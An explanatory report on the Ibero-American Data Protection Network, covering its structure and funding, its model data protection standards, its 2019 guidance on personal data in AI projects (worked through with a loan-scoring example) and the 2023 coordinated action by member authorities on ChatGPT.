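# The Ibero-American Data Protection Network (RIPD) and its work on AI

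## What the network is and who leads it

The Ibero-American Data Protection Network (Red Iberoamericana de Protección de Datos, or RIPD), founded in 2003, is a forum of public bodies from Latin America, Spain and Portugal that supervise how organisations use personal data. Members use it to exchange information, agree on guidance and, since an action on ChatGPT in 2023, coordinate their supervision of companies. The network has no power over companies, and its members have such power only in their own countries and under their own laws.

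Personal data are any information about a person whom someone could identify, whether by name, voice recording or location history. A data protection authority is the public body that supervises how organisations in its country use such data. An organisation's legal duties depend on its role. A controller decides why and how to use the data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's instructions. A bank that scores loan applicants with a model rented from a software company is a controller, and the software company is its processor. If the software company also keeps the applicants' files to train its own products, it becomes a controller for that use.

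AI has created new work for these authorities because developers train systems on material full of personal data and users then enter more. An authority can act on this use of data without waiting for an AI law. The fines can be large. In August 2026, Brazil's national data protection authority, the ANPD, fined TikTok R$153.7 million for failing to protect the data of children and adolescents (ANPD, 2026). The case rested on Brazil's general data protection law, and the network could not have brought it.

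### Founding and members

Delegations from 14 countries agreed to create the network at a meeting in La Antigua, Guatemala. The meeting took place on 1–6 June 2003, according to TEDIC, a Paraguayan digital rights organisation. The initiative came from Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, according to Muñoz del Arco's *Red Iberoamericana de Protección de Datos*, a set of slides from the AEPD's international division. That November, the region's heads of state and government backed the network at their summit in Santa Cruz de la Sierra, Bolivia.

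According to Muñoz del Arco, the region's first data protection laws date from about 2000 and were inspired by a Spanish statute of 1999. By 2023, 14 countries in the Americas had such laws. It is hard to tell how much of that growth the network caused, because governments also had a commercial reason to legislate. Companies can send personal data from the European Union without extra safeguards to countries whose protection the EU recognises as adequate, as it did for Argentina in 2003 and Uruguay in 2012.

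The network has 16 member authorities and 18 observers, according to the most recent count, in *Colombia and the Iberoamerican Data Protection Network (RIPD)* by Colombia's data protection authority, the Superintendence of Industry and Commerce (SIC). MLex's *Brazil elected to take lead in Ibero-American Data Protection Network* (2025) reports authorities from over 20 countries, and Hunton's *Mexico Elected to Lead the Ibero-American Data Protection Network* describes a consortium of 22 governments. These larger figures probably reflect the countries that may take part, since the network is open to the whole Ibero-American community of states, some of which have no data protection authority.

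The SIC does not name the 16. Members include the AEPD, the ANPD and the SIC itself, along with Argentina's Agency for Access to Public Information (AAIP), Uruguay's Regulatory and Control Unit for Personal Data (URCDP) and the Peruvian authority. Honduras's Institute for Access to Public Information and El Salvador's State Cybersecurity Agency joined in 2025, according to the AEPD's annual report, *Memoria Anual 2025*. The members are different kinds of institution. Some also handle freedom of information requests, and the Salvadoran one is a security agency. Observers include the Organization of American States, the Council of Europe, the European Data Protection Supervisor and, since 2025, the OECD and the World Bank Group.

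It is unclear whether new bodies have taken over Mexico's and Chile's seats in the network. Mexico's National Institute for Transparency, Access to Information and Personal Data Protection (INAI) was one of the network's most active members until the Mexican state abolished it in March 2025 and moved its data protection duties to a government ministry. Chile's Transparency Council, a freedom of information body, attended a 2019 forum of the network's member institutions (CPLT, 2019), but a law of December 2024 provides for a dedicated data protection agency. The AEPD reports that the network admitted new members in 2025, but neither the Mexican ministry nor the Chilean agency is among them. The question matters for Mexico because a ministry lacks the independence from government that the network's own model rules set out for a data protection authority.

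### How the network works

Members take their main decisions at an annual meeting, the Encuentro. At Cartagena, Colombia, in late May 2025, they chose a president and an executive committee, approved a five-year plan and admitted observers, according to *Ibero-American Data Protection Network XXII Meeting*, a note by the Argentine law firm Marval. They also created a working group on biometric data and, at Argentina's proposal, an observatory to follow technological and regulatory trends. Parts of the meeting are open to companies, academics and civil society. Members adopt some texts in closed session, including a 2023 declaration on neurodata (data about the brain and nervous system) (RIPD, 2023).

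One authority holds the presidency for two years. Members elected Mexico in 2010 and Brazil in 2025 unanimously, so neither vote shows what majority a contested election would need. The executive committee also serves for two years. Its members for 2025 to 2027 are the authorities of Argentina, Colombia, Peru and Uruguay. The committee's first task was to turn the five-year plan into an operational roadmap.

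The AEPD holds the permanent secretariat, which does the network's daily work. It coordinates the working groups, processes applications to join as a member or observer, manages agreements with bodies such as UNESCO, and seeks funding. It also supports Latin American governments that want to join the Council of Europe's data protection convention.

Most drafting happens in the working groups. Four groups existed after the September 2023 meeting, and AI was among their subjects, according to the URCDP's *Resolución N° 2A 2024* (2024). The AEPD lists six for 2025: biometrics, generative AI, digital identity, neurodata, digital violence and digital health. It leads the neurodata group. The groups met in Lima in April 2024 and in Brasília a year later, where they reviewed progress and agreed to continue preparing joint recommendations.

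Civil society has a recognised place alongside these organs. In a March 2018 open letter, *Carta a la Red Iberoamericana de Protección de Datos*, the Argentine civil rights association ADC and other organisations asked the network for ways to take part in its structure and meetings. At the end of that year, the network amended its regulations to recognise a Civil Society Forum, according to TEDIC's *Civil Society Forum of the Ibero-American Network of Data Protection*.

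### Presidencies

The first president was José Luis Piñar, then director of the AEPD, who served from 2003 to 2007 according to his curriculum vitae, *Dr José Luis Piñar*. Mexico later held the presidency at least twice. Its Federal Institute for Access to Information and Data Protection (IFAI), the forerunner of INAI, won the 2010 election. INAI was president in June 2016, according to RIPD's *Estándares de Protección de Datos Personales para los Estados Iberoamericanos* (2017), and chaired the May 2024 meeting, according to the Council of Europe's *Annual Plenary Meeting of the Ibero-American network* (2024). A dash in the table marks an unsettled date or name.

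| Period | Authority | Head of the authority |
|---|---|---|
| 2003–2007 | AEPD, Spain | José Luis Piñar |
| 2007–2010 | — | — |
| 2010–2012 | IFAI, Mexico | Jacqueline Peschard |
| 2012–2016 | — | — |
| In office June 2016 | INAI, Mexico | — |
| In office May 2024 | INAI, Mexico | — |
| — to May 2025 | SIC, Colombia | — |
| May 2025–2027 | ANPD, Brazil | Waldemar Ortunho to November 2026, then Iagê Zendron Miola (interim) |

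It is unclear when Colombia held the presidency. If its Superintendence of Industry and Commerce (SIC) handed over directly to Brazil, as the SIC's own page implies, its term must have begun after the May 2024 meeting. But the SIC also says that it led work on a guide of general recommendations on AI during its presidency, and the network approved a document matching that description in June 2019. Colombia may have held the presidency twice, or the page may combine work the SIC did at different times.

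The ANPD, which changed its name from Authority to Agency in 2025, is between leaders. Waldemar Ortunho, a reserve colonel appointed by President Jair Bolsonaro, led it from November 2020 to November 2026. When he left, 78% of the agency's sanction proceedings were unfinished, according to *Coronel Ortunho se despede da ANPD* (Queiroz, 2026).

*ANPD paga R$ 82,8 mil por consultoria* (Queiroz, 2026) reported that Iagê Zendron Miola was signing the ANPD's orders as interim head by 12 November. Lorenzo Cotino Hueso has been president of the AEPD since February 2025.

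### Spain's part

Spain has not held the presidency in any term on record since 2007, but it has kept the secretariat, and much of the network's activity depends on Spanish money and staff. For example, the *Resolución de 5 de agosto de 2026, de la Subsecretaría* (2026), published in the Boletín Oficial del Estado, contains an agreement of 8 July 2026 between the AEPD and Spain's development aid agency, AECID. The agreement covers two online courses on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a webinar on AI and data protection in 2027, and the network's 2027 annual meeting at AECID's training centre in Cartagena. AECID pays €35,734.42 of the €47,734.42 total cost, or about 75%, and the AEPD pays the remaining €12,000.

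These sums are small, hardly enough to buy control of a network of regulators, and who makes the decisions seems more important. The AEPD designs the activities and has the final say over the teachers, and the two agencies select the participants together. A monitoring committee can approve changes of date or venue, and its listed members all come from AECID or the AEPD. Neither the ANPD, which is the network's president, nor the executive committee has a seat on it. The courses also teach European law, although the officials who attend will mostly apply their own countries' laws.

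Some evidence suggests that Spain does not dominate the network. Mexico's INAI drafted its 2017 model rules, the observatory was Argentina's idea, and the secretariat has approached the Inter-American Development Bank and the UN's economic commission for the region about funding. The Ibero-American General Secretariat (SEGIB), the standing office of the region's summits, has also awarded the network support, but part of that award pays for study visits to the AEPD, where officials learn Spanish procedures. The presidency rotates, and its holder can shape the agenda, but the administration has stayed in Madrid.

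That leaves the network vulnerable to the AEPD's problems. Complaints to the agency rose 64% in 2025, to 30,931, and its backlog more than doubled to 13,199. The agency's leaders write in the AEPD report that they must concentrate limited resources on the cases that most affect people. If they came to see running the secretariat as a distraction, the network would have no other member obviously ready to take over.

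### The plan for 2026 to 2030

AI comes first in the strategic plan that members approved at Cartagena in 2025. The AEPD lists the plan's priorities as the regulation and supervision of AI, biometric data, the protection of children and vulnerable groups, and international data transfers. The SIC's list also includes neurotechnology and data spaces (arrangements for sharing data between organisations). Marval groups the work under three aims: high standards of protection, training for the authorities, and closer regional and international cooperation.

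The previous plan, for 2021 to 2025, already had members moving towards investigations in cases that affected people across the network's countries. The ChatGPT action was the first attempt at this. Members also tried to strengthen the law by seeking an opinion from the Inter-American Court of Human Rights on the right to data protection, but suspended the effort in 2025. The network's remaining work is mostly guidance, training and voluntary coordination. Members' open letter to large data companies, issued at Cartagena, promotes better practice and cooperation with the authorities but does not bind the companies.

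### The General Standards of 2017

The network's main legal text is a set of model rules, the Personal Data Protection Standards for Ibero-American States (the General Standards). Members supported data protection initiatives of the Organization of American States in 2013 and 2014 but, by Muñoz del Arco's account, declined to sign up to one in 2015. In 2016 they decided to write their own standards, and that October the region's heads of government asked the network for a proposal on cooperation in data protection. Members approved the standards on 20 June 2017 in Santiago, Chile.

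The General Standards are meant for legislators, who can take provisions from them when writing or updating a data protection law. Companies that work in several countries then face similar duties in each. The standards draw on the GDPR, the OECD's privacy guidelines and the Council of Europe's Convention 108. They require controllers to manage risks, build privacy into their systems from the design stage and carry out impact assessments, which document the risks to people before their data is used. Supervisory authorities must be independent, with adequate resources and powers to investigate and punish, and people must be able to challenge the authorities' decisions in court.

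The General Standards do not bind anyone by themselves, because they are not a treaty and the authorities that approved them cannot legislate for their countries. RIPD (2017) describes the network as a permanent forum for exchanging information, which fairly reflects its legal weight. Members revised the standards in May 2026, and Marval's *RIPD Advances Regional Data Privacy Agenda* (2026) describes the new version as non-binding too. A duty in the standards binds a company only once a national parliament has written it into law. Bolivia was still working on a data protection bill in 2023, six years after the vote in Santiago.

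## The 2019 guidance on personal data in AI projects

The network's first guidance on AI consists of two non-binding documents, which members approved on 21 June 2019 in Naucalpan de Juárez, Mexico. The General Recommendations give developers of AI products ten pieces of advice. The Specific Guidelines are more detailed and apply the General Standards of 2017 to AI article by article.

### Origins and drafting

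The world's privacy authorities took up AI and robotics at their 2016 conference in Marrakech, according to RIPD's *Orientaciones Específicas para el Cumplimiento de los Principios y Derechos* (2019), the Spanish text of the Specific Guidelines. Two years later, in Brussels, the conference adopted a declaration on ethics and data protection in AI with six guiding principles. The Global Privacy Assembly, as the conference is now called, dates the declaration to 23 October 2018 in its *Risks for Rights and Freedoms of Individuals Posed by Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2022).

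Two separate consultations followed. The world conference held one on its declaration, and Latin American digital rights groups replied in May 2019 with ADC's *Ética y protección de datos en la inteligencia artificial*, which argues for including the perspectives of the Global South. The network held the other on the Specific Guidelines and considered the comments when it wrote the final version. The published text does not identify the respondents or the changes, so it is hard to tell how much the comments affected it.

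In its *Sandbox sobre privacidad desde el diseño y por defecto* (2021), Colombia's SIC writes that it has "led and contributed to" the drafting of documents on AI, and gives the General Recommendations as an example. The phrase does not make clear whether the SIC led the work on this document or only contributed to it.

Some circumstantial evidence suggests that the SIC led the drafting. The SIC dates its work on AI from 18 March 2019, three months before the vote. The same date appears in Remolina Angarita's *Tratamiento de datos personales e inteligencia artificial*, slides that the SIC's head of data protection presented in January 2020. The slides show the date beside a question about how much priority to give to recommendations for creators of AI systems, so the SIC may have been testing a draft that day. An Australian university library also got its copy of RIPD's *General Recommendations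 for the Processing of Personal Data in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) from the SIC's website, although the library's record lists the network as the author. The SIC probably led the drafting, but nearly all the evidence comes from the SIC.

The Specific Guidelines do not name a drafter. Mexico's INAI is a plausible guess because it had drafted the General Standards, which the guidelines follow closely.

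### The General Recommendations

Brian Nougrères (2023), in *Principles of transparency and explainability in the processing of personal data*, a report to the UN General Assembly by its Special Rapporteur on the right to privacy, lists the ten recommendations. In slightly shortened form, they advise developers to:

1. comply with local rules on personal data;
2. conduct privacy impact assessments;
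3. build in privacy, ethics and security by design and by default;
4. put the principle of accountability into practice;
5. design suitable governance for personal data within the organisation;
6. take measures to apply the data protection principles in AI projects;
7. respect people's rights over their data and provide effective ways to use them;
8. ensure the quality of personal data;
9. use anonymisation tools;
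10. increase trust and transparency.

Most of the list would apply to any software that handles personal data, and the first item only tells developers to obey the law. The advice under the headings is more useful. Mejía, a manager at EY Law, summarises it in *¿Cómo convertir un riesgo en beneficio?*, an article in a Peruvian business magazine. On data quality, for example, developers should record where data came from, audit it, score its veracity, update it and keep separate datasets for checking the system's decisions. On anonymisation, he suggests first asking whether a project needs to identify anyone.

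### The Specific Guidelines applied to a lender

Suppose a lender uses a software vendor's model to score online loan applicants. The model uses income, existing debts and repayment history, and the lender's website automatically refuses anyone whose score is too low. The lender is the controller, and the vendor starts out as its processor.

The lender first needs a legal basis for using applicants' personal data. The General Standards provide nine, including consent, a legal obligation, the performance or preparation of a contract, and legitimate interests that the person's rights do not outweigh. A loan application is a step toward a contract, so the lender probably does not need consent to score it. To train a new model on past applicants' files, the lender would have to show that this purpose is compatible with the original one, or find a separate legal basis.

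If the lender does rely on consent, the applicant must give it freely, for specific purposes and with knowledge of the consequences. Where national law allows, RIPD accepts tacit consent, meaning the person has seen a privacy notice and not objected. The controller then needs no record that the person agreed. Tacit consent gives weak protection to an applicant who may not have understood that a model would be used to assess her application. It is also hard to reconcile with advice elsewhere in the guidelines to document consent.

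The lender should state explicitly that it will use the data for AI and tell applicants that the process is automated. If it obtains repayment histories from a credit bureau, it should disclose that source and check that the bureau has told people about the use in AI. The guidelines suggest videos, cartoons and standard icons to make these notices easier to understand.

The lender's notice should explain in plain language how the model basically works and how it weighs and correlates the data. It need not explain the algorithms in full, and the lender does not have to publish the model. An applicant who makes an access request should receive more detail. For example, the lender could explain the variables and, if possible, their weights, and describe the input data and expected output. It should also consider letting the applicant check her profile and the sources behind it. The notice might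 state that repayment history counts most, while the reply to an access request might add that it makes up half of the score.

These two rules are compatible, but the access rule works best for simple models. A basic scoring formula has fixed weights, but in a more complex model the influence of one variable can depend on the values of the others, so a single list of weights could mislead the applicant. The guidelines do not set a minimum for such cases. Spain's AEPD was more specific in its February 2020 guidance, which Brian Nougrères quotes. Its examples of relevant information include the age of the data, the model's error values and whether qualified people supervise it.

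The lender should collect only the data the score requires. If it also wanted applicants' location histories, it would have to show why it needed them. RIPD warns that irrelevant data can lead an algorithm to coincidental correlations. Developers often cannot know at the start which data they will need, so the guidelines recommend repeated reviews. They also suggest synthetic data, meaning artificial records that imitate real ones. The lender could test its software on synthetic applicants, but it would still have to train the model on real repayment cases or on data that reflects them.

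Fairness rules out arbitrary discrimination based on origin, religion, health, gender, disability and economic condition, among other characteristics. Economic condition is difficult for a lender, which has to judge whether applicants can repay. Because the guidelines rule out only arbitrary treatment, the lender could use income, but it would have trouble justifying a penalty for everyone who lives in a poor district. It should monitor the model constantly for bias and produce reports and statistics. But the guidelines don't specify how to measure bias, so two lenders could follow them and measure quite different things.

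The lender should also keep the data accurate and up to date, set time limits for storing it, and delete it securely when those limits expire. To show that it has complied, it should keep records of how the developers selected the data, built the algorithm and tested it before use. Its security measures should match the risk and make the system resilient to attack. The General Standards require the lender to notify the authority and the affected applicants of any security breach without delay, unless it can show that the breach poses no risk to the applicants' rights.

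Before launch, the lender should carry out an impact assessment that considers whether scoring people in this way is necessary and proportionate, identifies the risks to applicants and evaluates the measures against them. The risks would include wrongful refusals, biased scores and leaks of financial records. The lender should repeat the assessment periodically and keep it on file in case the authority inspects it.

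### The contract with the vendor

The contract should define the purpose and duration of the vendor's work, the types of data and the people concerned. It should also require the vendor to:

- use the data only for the lender's purposes;
- keep the data secure and confidential, and report breaches;
- allow inspections by the lender or the authority;
- delete, return or pass on the data when the work ends.

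RIPD recommends especially precise instructions for AI projects because it is hard to tell controllers and processors apart in AI development. A vendor that processes data for a lender, for example, must also cooperate with the lender on legal compliance. That duty could cover the information about variables and weights that the lender needs to answer access requests, but a careful lender would use the contract to require the vendor to provide it.

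If the vendor disregards the instructions and makes its own decisions about the data, it becomes a controller. Under a footnote in the guidelines, an organisation that analyses data for AI development is also a controller if it has enough freedom and expertise to decide which data to obtain and how to apply its own techniques. The vendor therefore remains a processor if the lender chooses the variables and the method, but becomes a controller with its own duties to applicants if it selects the data sources and designs the score itself. Many AI vendors would probably meet this test, since clients hire them for that expertise.

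### Automated decisions

The lender's automatic loan refusals also clearly fall under a separate right in the General Standards. People have the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that evaluates personal aspects such as their economic situation, health, reliability or behaviour, if those decisions have legal effects on them or affect them significantly.

There are three exceptions:

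- The automated processing is necessary to enter into or perform a contract with the person.
- National law authorises it.
- The person has given demonstrable consent.

The lender would probably try the contract exception first. It would then have to explain why the contract needs a fully automated decision when staff could review applications. The lender could rely on consent instead, but tacit consent would hardly be enough, because the lender would struggle to demonstrate an agreement it had no record of.

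Under the contract and consent exceptions, the applicant can still obtain human intervention, receive an explanation, express her view and challenge the decision. If the credit bureau had attributed someone else's unpaid debt to her, she could ask a member of staff to review the case, learn that the debt had lowered her score, explain the mistake and contest the refusal. She could also use her right to rectification to demand that the record be corrected.

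The General Standards do not require these safeguards for decisions that national law authorises. The AI guidance mostly fills this gap by advising controllers to offer human intervention and an explanation whenever they use automated processing, and to let people challenge a decision even where the basic right does not apply. But this is only advice, and a legislature that copied the 2017 article would still omit the safeguards for decisions authorised by law.

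A further rule, with no exceptions, bars controllers from automated processing that discriminates against people because of their ethnic origin, beliefs, union membership, political opinions, health, sex life or orientation, or genetic or biometric data. The list omits gender and disability, so if the lender's model disadvantaged women, they would have to rely on the guidelines' broader advice on fairness or on other national laws.

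The word "solely" creates another weakness. The lender could have an employee approve every refusal with a click and argue that a human made the decision. The guidelines contain no test of how much the employee must do. Mejía worries instead that this right could to some extent hinder AI projects. The exceptions make that less of a concern, since the lender can automate most of its work if it has a valid basis and keeps staff available for reviews.

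### Problems with the text

The guidelines recommend impact assessments in more cases than the General Standards require them. The standards require one only when processing is likely to pose a high risk to people's data protection rights. RIPD recommends one for AI whenever the project processes personal data, the AI might seem particularly intrusive, or its results could lead to decisions that affect people. The first condition makes the other two almost redundant, because it covers even a small shop that uses AI to sort customers' emails.

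This may be a drafting error, since requiring all three conditions together would make more sense, or it may be deliberate caution about a new technology. Either way, the broad rule could waste effort on trivial systems. The lender's scoring would probably count as high risk even under a narrower rule, because it could shut people out of credit.

The right to portability is narrower. People can obtain a copy of the data they have supplied, in a format that another controller can use, but not information that the controller has inferred from it. The loan applicant could take her income records to a competing lender but not her score. This is arguably reasonable because a score reflects the vendor's methods as well as her data. She could still ask to see her profile through the right of access. The network returned to inferred data in its 2026 standards on AI.

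The guidelines are least suited to chatbots trained on text from the web. They are written for a controller that knows whose data it holds and can notify those people. A developer that copies millions of web pages usually cannot contact everyone they mention, and it could hardly check whether each original publisher had announced a use in AI. The accuracy rule covers only the data that goes into a system, but a chatbot can produce a false statement about someone even if no document in its training data contains that error. Some of the advice still applies, such as telling people when they are dealing with AI, but most of it fits the lender much better.

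### Use since 2019

The texts reached a worldwide audience through the UN. In her report, Brian Nougrères repeats nine of the network's measures on transparency and quotes its position that controllers need not fully explain their algorithms. She also refers readers to a diagram in the General Recommendations of problems that affect algorithms. She presents the guidance as an example of work towards AI that respects human rights, but does not assess whether the advice is sound or whether anyone follows it.

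Colombia is an example of national use. In April 2021, the SIC set out a regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which it would advise organisations on AI projects for e-commerce, advertising or marketing. Projects had to be at the design stage, before any processing of personal data, and participants remained subject to the law. The SIC cites the network's guidance in support of privacy by design and impact assessments, but it also writes that the network's guide repeated recommendations from the SIC's own 2019 guides. This weakens the citation as evidence of the network's influence, because the network may have taken these ideas from Colombia.

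Mejía urges companies in Peru to base their compliance programmes on the recommendations because the Peruvian authority has stepped up its inspections and sanctions. The pressure to follow the network's advice therefore comes from national enforcement.

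## The coordinated action on ChatGPT in 2023

The first company the network supervised jointly was OpenAI, the American developer of the chatbot ChatGPT. European authorities had acted first. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, and the company took ChatGPT offline there for about four weeks. *Spain initiates pre-investigative proceedings against OpenAI, owner of ChatGPT* (Cañedo and Rodriguez Castro, 2023) reports that in early April, Spain's AEPD asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where EU authorities coordinate their work, to make ChatGPT a priority for joint action.

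On 13 April the AEPD announced its own preliminary investigation. Telecinco's *España inicia una investigación a OpenAI, propietaria de ChatGPT* (2023) reports that the agency acted without waiting for a complaint and cited a possible breach of the law. On the same day the EDPB decided to set up a task force on ChatGPT to "foster cooperation and to exchange information" on possible enforcement, according to an EDPB statement quoted by Daily Sabah.

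The network followed Italy and Spain on 8 May 2023, 25 days after Spain had opened its case. The Spanish case probably influenced the network's action, because Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, also holds the network's secretariat. The network did not prompt the Italian case, since Italy is not a member.

### The announcement of 8 May 2023

The network announced that ChatGPT might put its users' rights at risk and gave five main reasons. DataGuidance's *International* (2023), a news notice published two days later, lists them.

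The first issue was the legal basis for using personal data and the information OpenAI gave people about that use. The second was whether people could exercise their rights, such as the right to access their data or have errors corrected. Correcting errors is harder with a chatbot than with a customer database because the developer can't simply look up a false statement in the model and edit it.

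The network also raised concerns about the possible transfer of data to third parties without consent and the lack of age controls to keep minors out. It complained that nobody knew whether OpenAI's security measures were adequate. This worry had some basis, because a bug on 20 March had let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations.

These were reasons to investigate, and the network had not yet established that OpenAI had broken any law. The reasons follow the principles of the 2019 guidance fairly closely. But the announcement focused on users, while much of the personal data in a chatbot's training material is about people who may never have used the chatbot. The network addressed publicly available data more directly in its 2026 standards.

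The RIPD's 16 authorities proposed "to initiate supervision" of ChatGPT and to coordinate their actions, according to IAPP's *RIPD launches coordinated action against ChatGPT*. "Supervision" could mean anything from reading a privacy policy to opening formal proceedings, so the announcement left each authority wide discretion.

The network advised users to read ChatGPT's privacy policy before providing personal data. A week later, Colombia's SIC gave similar advice and added that people should consider whether to share data at all and treat the chatbot's answers with caution. This advice is sensible for users who might enter sensitive data, such as a medical report, but it does not help a person about whom ChatGPT invents a criminal record in reply to someone else's question.

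### How a coordinated action works

The network has no investigative powers, so a coordinated action is a set of separate national cases. Each authority decides whether to open a case, sends its own questions and reaches a decision under its own law. The authorities can agree on which questions to ask and compare their legal reasoning, but a finding in one country has no legal force in another.

If OpenAI told the SIC how it detects children's accounts, the SIC could suggest that Uruguay's authority, the URCDP, ask about the same thing. The URCDP would still have to obtain the evidence in its own proceedings, and confidentiality rules might prevent the SIC from passing on OpenAI's answer.

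Even so, the arrangement could help small authorities. A small authority may have no one who understands how developers train language models, and it could use a larger authority's work. OpenAI might also take a request from 16 authorities more seriously than one from a single authority in a small market. But no authority is responsible for completing the action, and if every member waits for another to do the technical work, it can lapse without anyone deciding to end it.

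The members also start from very different legal positions. In *Actualización de los estándares de protección de datos de la Red Iberoamericana*, a study for the Ibero-American General Secretariat, Remolina Angarita (2026) says coordination among the region's legal systems is viable only if every country has a general data protection law. By his count, 4 of the 22 countries have none: Bolivia, Guatemala, Honduras and Venezuela. Honduras's access to information institute nevertheless joined the network in 2025. He also calls for countries to update their existing laws and for authorities to cooperate more closely.

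Having a law doesn't guarantee much enforcement either. Remolina Angarita reports that Spain's AEPD imposed 357 sanctions in 2023, worth more than €16 million in total. Panama's authority had imposed eight fines in roughly the first year of its law, and the three he describes ranged from 1,000 to 4,000 balboas (US$1,000 to US$4,000). A fine of that size would hardly affect OpenAI's decisions.

The network's working group on generative AI was an obvious place to continue the work, but the network's groups include companies and civil society organisations as well as authorities, according to URCDP's *Resolución N° 8 2025* (2025). Their mixed membership is useful for drafting guidance but much less useful for discussing evidence against a company. Authorities that wanted to share confidential material would need a separate channel.

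### Reaching a company with no local office

An authority that wants to act against a foreign developer has to show that its law applies. The GDPR makes this fairly easy, because it covers companies outside the EU that offer services to people inside it. The network's non-binding General Standards recommend a similar rule.

Colombia's Law 1581 of 2012 is less clear. Article 2 covers processing in Colombia, and also controllers based elsewhere if international rules or treaties subject them to Colombian law. When someone in Bogotá types a question into ChatGPT, the SIC could argue that OpenAI collects the data in Colombia, but OpenAI could reply that it processes the data on servers abroad. The SIC's argument is even weaker for training data, which a developer can copy from the web without dealing with anyone in Colombia.

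An authority that wins that argument can ask questions, but it still needs answers from a company whose staff and documents are in another country. It also needs a way to collect any fine it imposes. Collecting fines is difficult even within a country. Peru's authority imposed more than S/7.6 million in fines in 2023 and collected about S/2.76 million, or 36%. Remolina Angarita attributes the difference to discounts for early payment, pending collection proceedings and court challenges. If a foreign company has no local assets to seize, the authority may depend on the company's willingness to pay.

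The SIC's case against Worldcoin, a project that paid people to have their irises scanned, shows what an authority can do when a foreign company operates physically in its country. In July 2026 the SIC confirmed the immediate and permanent closure of the Colombian operation of World Foundation and Tools for Humanity, the organisations behind Worldcoin, and ordered them to delete all the information they had collected, according to *SIC dejó en firme el cierre de Worldcoin y Tools for Humanity* (Zapata Quinchía, 2026). Iris scanning requires equipment and customers in the same room, but OpenAI can offer ChatGPT through a website alone, so a country that wanted to block it would need OpenAI's cooperation or an order to internet providers.

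OpenAI cooperated with Italy in 2023 even though it had no office in the EU at the time. This suggests that a local office matters less than a large market and a credible threat of fines. Fines under the GDPR can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A joint position across Latin America might give the network's members some of the same influence, but only if several of them were willing to act on it.

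### What the national authorities did

Colombia and Spain are the two members known to have opened a case against OpenAI. The table also covers Argentina and Uruguay, for which there is no known public record of a ChatGPT case. It is unclear whether the authorities of Mexico, Peru, Brazil and Costa Rica opened cases. A Mexican case would also have had to continue after INAI was abolished in 2025.

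| Authority | Step | Legal basis | Outcome | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIC, Colombia | Investigation of OpenAI on its own initiative | Law 1581 of 2012 | No public decision found | Announced 15 May 2023 |
| AEPD, Spain | Preliminary investigation of OpenAI | GDPR | Unclear | Announced 13 April 2023 |
| AAIP, Argentina | General programme on AI and personal data | Resolution 161/23 | No ChatGPT case found | 4 September 2023 |
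| URCDP, Uruguay | Joined the network's discussions in Lima | None needed for the discussions | No ChatGPT case found | 1–3 April 2024 |

One week after the network's announcement, Colombia's SIC opened an investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC. The SIC's *Superindustria le pone la lupa a la aplicación "Chat-GPT"* (2023) explicitly describes the investigation as part of the coordinated work. The investigation is the clearest evidence that the announcement led to a formal step.

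The investigation centred on accountability, which Colombian law calls demonstrated responsibility. Under this principle, a company must be able to prove that it has taken suitable measures to protect personal data. Choosing this focus was practical for the SIC, which had little inside knowledge of ChatGPT. It could ask OpenAI for policies, risk assessments and records, and treat inadequate answers as a problem in themselves, without first proving that the company had leaked a particular file or misled a particular user.

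The possible penalties were moderate for a company of OpenAI's size. Article 23 of Law 1581 allows fines of up to 2,000 monthly minimum wages, which in 2023 came to 2.32 billion pesos, or roughly half a million US dollars. The SIC can also suspend data processing for up to six months. It can permanently close an operation that handles sensitive data, as it later did with Worldcoin. Losing access to Colombian users would probably have mattered more to OpenAI than the fine.

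No public decision penalising or clearing OpenAI in the case has turned up. The SIC's *Formato Único Acta de Informe de Gestión* (2026), a handover report by its departing head, covers February 2024 to March 2026. Its summary of work on personal data does not mention OpenAI. The summary does include investigations of Meta over AI training and of the chatbot Grok over sexualised images, as well as sanctions against Tools for Humanity, the online marketplace MercadoLibre and two telephone companies.

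The SIC probably did not impose a sanction over ChatGPT in those two years, because a sanction involving the world's best-known chatbot would have been an obvious highlight to include in the summary. The summary could have left out an inconclusive investigation. The SIC may have closed the case quietly before February 2024, or the case may still be open.

Workload may be part of the explanation. The SIC handled more than 132,000 data protection complaints in 2024 and 2025, and opened more than 300 investigations or sets of charges. In August 2024 it also issued general guidelines, *Lineamientos sobre el Tratamiento de Datos personales en Sistemas de Inteligencia Artificial*, for all the organisations it supervises on data protection. These can reach many more companies than one case, but they do not establish whether OpenAI complied with Colombian law in 2023.

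Argentina went straight to general policy. In September 2023, its data protection authority, the AAIP, created a programme to promote transparency and data protection in the use of AI, according to Fernández's *Argentina's AAIP creates AI transparency and protection of personal data program*. The programme is meant to build the state's capacity to analyse and regulate AI. It is not an action against OpenAI, though it could help with a later investigation of a chatbot.

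A travel authorisation by Presidencia de Uruguay (2024) lists ChatGPT, Worldcoin and digital violence among the subjects the region's authorities were working on together. Working groups were due to present their conclusions for debate in Lima in April 2024. Uruguay budgeted about US$1,775 for one lawyer's flight, insurance and expenses, and the organisers covered only two meals, so attending depended on what each authority could afford.

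The Lima meeting suggests that the ChatGPT work was still under way 11 months after the announcement. It is unclear whether the conclusions concerned OpenAI's compliance or generative AI in general. The network does not appear to have published joint findings. Digital Policy Alert's *Announced Ibero-American Network coordinated action in investigation into ChatGPT data processing practices*, an entry in a tracker of digital regulation, lists only the announcement of 8 May 2023 and still classes the matter as under deliberation, though the tracker could have missed a later document. It is unclear whether OpenAI replied to the network.

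### Spain's case and the European task force

Until 15 February 2024, Spain's authority, like every other national authority in the EU, could investigate OpenAI independently. On that date, OpenAI's Irish subsidiary brought the company under the EU's one-stop-shop system. Ireland's authority has since been expected to take the lead for the whole EU, according to The Decoder's *EU data watchdogs tell OpenAI there's more work to do on ChatGPT*.

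It is unclear what became of the AEPD's preliminary investigation. Italy's case suggests that the move to Ireland did not automatically end it. The Garante adopted its decision against OpenAI on 2 November 2024, more than eight months after the change, and fined the company €15 million (Chiara, 2025). It also ordered a six-month public information campaign. Spain could probably have continued investigating OpenAI's earlier conduct in the same way.

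The Italian decision also gives some support to the network's concerns. The Garante found violations of GDPR rules, including those on legal basis, information to users, children's consent and notification of data breaches. The first three closely match points in the network's announcement. OpenAI said it would appeal, so the findings may not be final, but they show that an authority with sufficient powers could build a case on these concerns.

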